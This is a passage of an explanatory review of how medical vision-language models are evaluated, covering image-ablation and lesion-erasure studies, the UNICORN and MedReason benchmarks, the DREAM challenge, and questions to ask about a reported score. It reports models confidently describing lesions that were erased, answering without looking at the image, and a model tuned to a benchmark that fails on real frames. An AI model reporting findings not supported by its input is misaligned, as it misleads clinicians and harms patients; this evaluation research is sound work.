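Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight freely available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One, a medical language model, received only the text. It answered 55.3% correctly, a higher score than two of the systems that also received the X-rays. On a subset in which every finding was present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered yes.

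The researchers then swapped each X-ray for one from another patient with the opposite correct answer. Four systems used the image to some extent, but they changed only about half of the answers they had got right. Another system answered yes to every question. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Leading commercial models have the same weakness. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and two other models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. In every case, the models' accuracy without the images was greater than the accuracy the images added. For example, a model that scored 60% with the images would have scored more than 30% without them. This comparison somewhat overstates the weakness, because guessing among five options already gives 20%.

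*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models on 175 multiple-choice questions with the images removed, though clinicians had agreed that the questions were impossible to answer without them. Most models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, perhaps because they had memorised the questions or knew which diagnoses are common. GPT-4o scored lowest, at 3.4%, because it often refused to answer, which was the sensible response.

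In *OpenMedReason* (2026), giving five models blank images lowered their accuracy by roughly 25% and their reasoning scores by 30% to 51%. Checking the reasoning may therefore expose some correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning.

Blank images are a crude test, however, because a model may notice that the picture is missing and still pay little attention to the lesion when there is one. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used a finer method:

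1. Take an image with a lesion that an expert has outlined, such as a polyp in a colonoscopy picture.
2. Make one copy in which software paints over the lesion with plausible tissue.
3. Make a control copy in which the software paints over an area of the same shape elsewhere and leaves the lesion alone.
4. Ask the model the same question about each, for instance whether there is a polyp.
5. Take the share of erased images on which the model does not confirm a lesion, because it answers "absent" or refers the case, and subtract the same share for the control images.

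The result is 1 for a model that always responds correctly to the lesion, and 0 for one that always gives the same answer or reacts only to signs of editing. Nine commercial models scored between 0.27 and 0.47. They recognised 83% to 89% of the lesions that were there, but also reported many that were not:

| Model | Lesions recognised | Erased lesions still reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 41% |
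| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 59% |

When the researchers gave the nine models a plain grey image instead, none of the outputs mentioned a lesion and all of them included a request for a better picture. Testing with only blank images would have missed the problem.

A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images had been edited, still saw the lesion in 16 of the 36 images from which it had been erased. On the other 20, the nine models reported the lesion 43% of the time (confidence interval 32% to 56%), so the problem is real but its size is uncertain. On ordinary images without a lesion, the models raised false alarms 9% to 31% of the time.

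Gurram and colleagues also found that a high benchmark score did not carry over to new images. They trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images like those in the test. It reported only 10% of the erased lesions and scored 0.76, far ahead of every commercial model. On 103 pairs of real colonoscopy frames, one with a polyp and one without, each pair from the same patient, its score fell to 0.24, no better than that of the model they had started from. On images from four new datasets, it recognised 48% of the lesions, down from 85%, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 87% to 74%. After they added real frames and X-rays to the training, a new version scored 0.61 on colonoscopies from another hospital.

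### How UNICORN and MedReason respond

UNICORN, the benchmark of 20 tasks with private test data, avoids text shortcuts in its 11 image-only tasks by using the team's model only to describe images. The model converts each image into a list of numbers, without knowing whether the image is an example or a test case. The organisers then train a small program to turn these numbers into answers, typically using 48 labelled examples per task. Stegeman and colleagues explain that this program starts untrained, so a good score must come mostly from what the team's model extracted from the image.

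Researchers can use this score to judge how well a model describes medical images, but it is little help in judging whether a chatbot's answers to a doctor can be trusted. Only one of the 20 tasks combines images and language. In that task, models write captions for microscope slides, and the metrics mainly compare their wording with a reference caption's. A caption could get the diagnosis wrong and still share most of its words with the reference.

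*Benchmarking Medical MLLM Reasoning under Domain Shift* (2026) describes the design of MedReason, a 2026 MICCAI challenge that directly tests how systems answer questions about images. Each team submits one system that answers both multiple-choice and open questions, and it must explain its reasoning for the open ones. The hidden images include low-dose X-rays, which are grainier than usual, and brain scans from 7-tesla MRI machines, which are much stronger than those in most hospitals.

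Unfamiliar images make memorised answers less useful, and the organisers can check the explanations as well as the answers. But a model can write a convincing explanation for a guess. The official ranking combines multiple-choice accuracy with two scores for open answers, but it doesn't measure how much a system's performance drops without the image. The organisers could measure this with little extra work by running every entry a second time with swapped or blank images.

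### Whether challenges reward the right things

Supporters of challenges can point to DREAM, where the 20 best entries ranked in almost the same order in Sweden as in the United States (correlation 0.98). The women were ordinary screening patients and the reference came from biopsies, so a team that did well had solved something close to the real problem. A company then built a useful product on the winning entry.

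Critics reply that organisers tend to choose problems with available data and simple metrics, and that teams then optimise for those. Reinke and colleagues describe a "disconnect between leaderboard success and clinical relevance". Even DREAM partly fits this description. Its ranking measured how well algorithms read mammograms on their own, whereas MammoScreen needed to help a radiologist, which the challenge had not asked any team to do.

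The correlation of 0.98 is also easier to achieve than it looks, because the teams' scores were widely spread. Half of the teams in DREAM had an AUROC below 0.611, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the winner reached 0.855. Gaps this large tend to persist when the methods are tested at another hospital, but a lead of 0.01 may not. Challenges therefore seem reasonably good at separating strong methods from weak ones when the data are representative, but much less reliable for choosing among the top few or predicting how a method will perform in a clinic.

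### Questions to ask about a score

Suppose a paper claims that a new method outlines liver tumours better than an older one, reporting "DSC 0.86 against 0.85 on 62 scans from one hospital". A reader can ask the following questions in order, stopping if an answer rules out the intended use.

1. *What would the score help someone decide?* If radiologists will correct every outline, the minutes saved matter more than the Dice score. If surgeons will cut along the outline, they need to know how often it falls short of the tumour and by how much.
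2. *Who drew the reference outlines?* If one radiologist drew them all, the extra 0.01 may come from copying that person's habits.
3. *Were the test patients new to both methods?* If not, leakage could easily have raised a score by more than the 0.01 claimed here.
4. *What does the average hide?* On 62 scans, a single outline that scores 0.23 instead of 0.85 lowers the mean by 0.01. One failure by the older method could explain the entire lead, so the reader should look for a plot of all 62 scores.
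5. *Could the lead be luck?* As calculated earlier, with typical variation between patients there is a 26% probability that the new method is no better than the old one.
6. *Was the comparison fair?* If the new method had more training data, tuning or computing power, its new idea may have contributed nothing.
7. *Does the result hold elsewhere?* With one hospital, nobody knows. The authors should test both finished methods at a second hospital without adjusting them.
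8. *Do doctors do better with it?* The paper has no evidence on this. A reader study would have to compare surgeons' plans with the new method, with the old one and without either.
9. *Do patients do better?* A difference of 0.01 is too small to justify a trial of the new method against the old one. If neither is in use yet, a trial of either against current practice would be more worthwhile.
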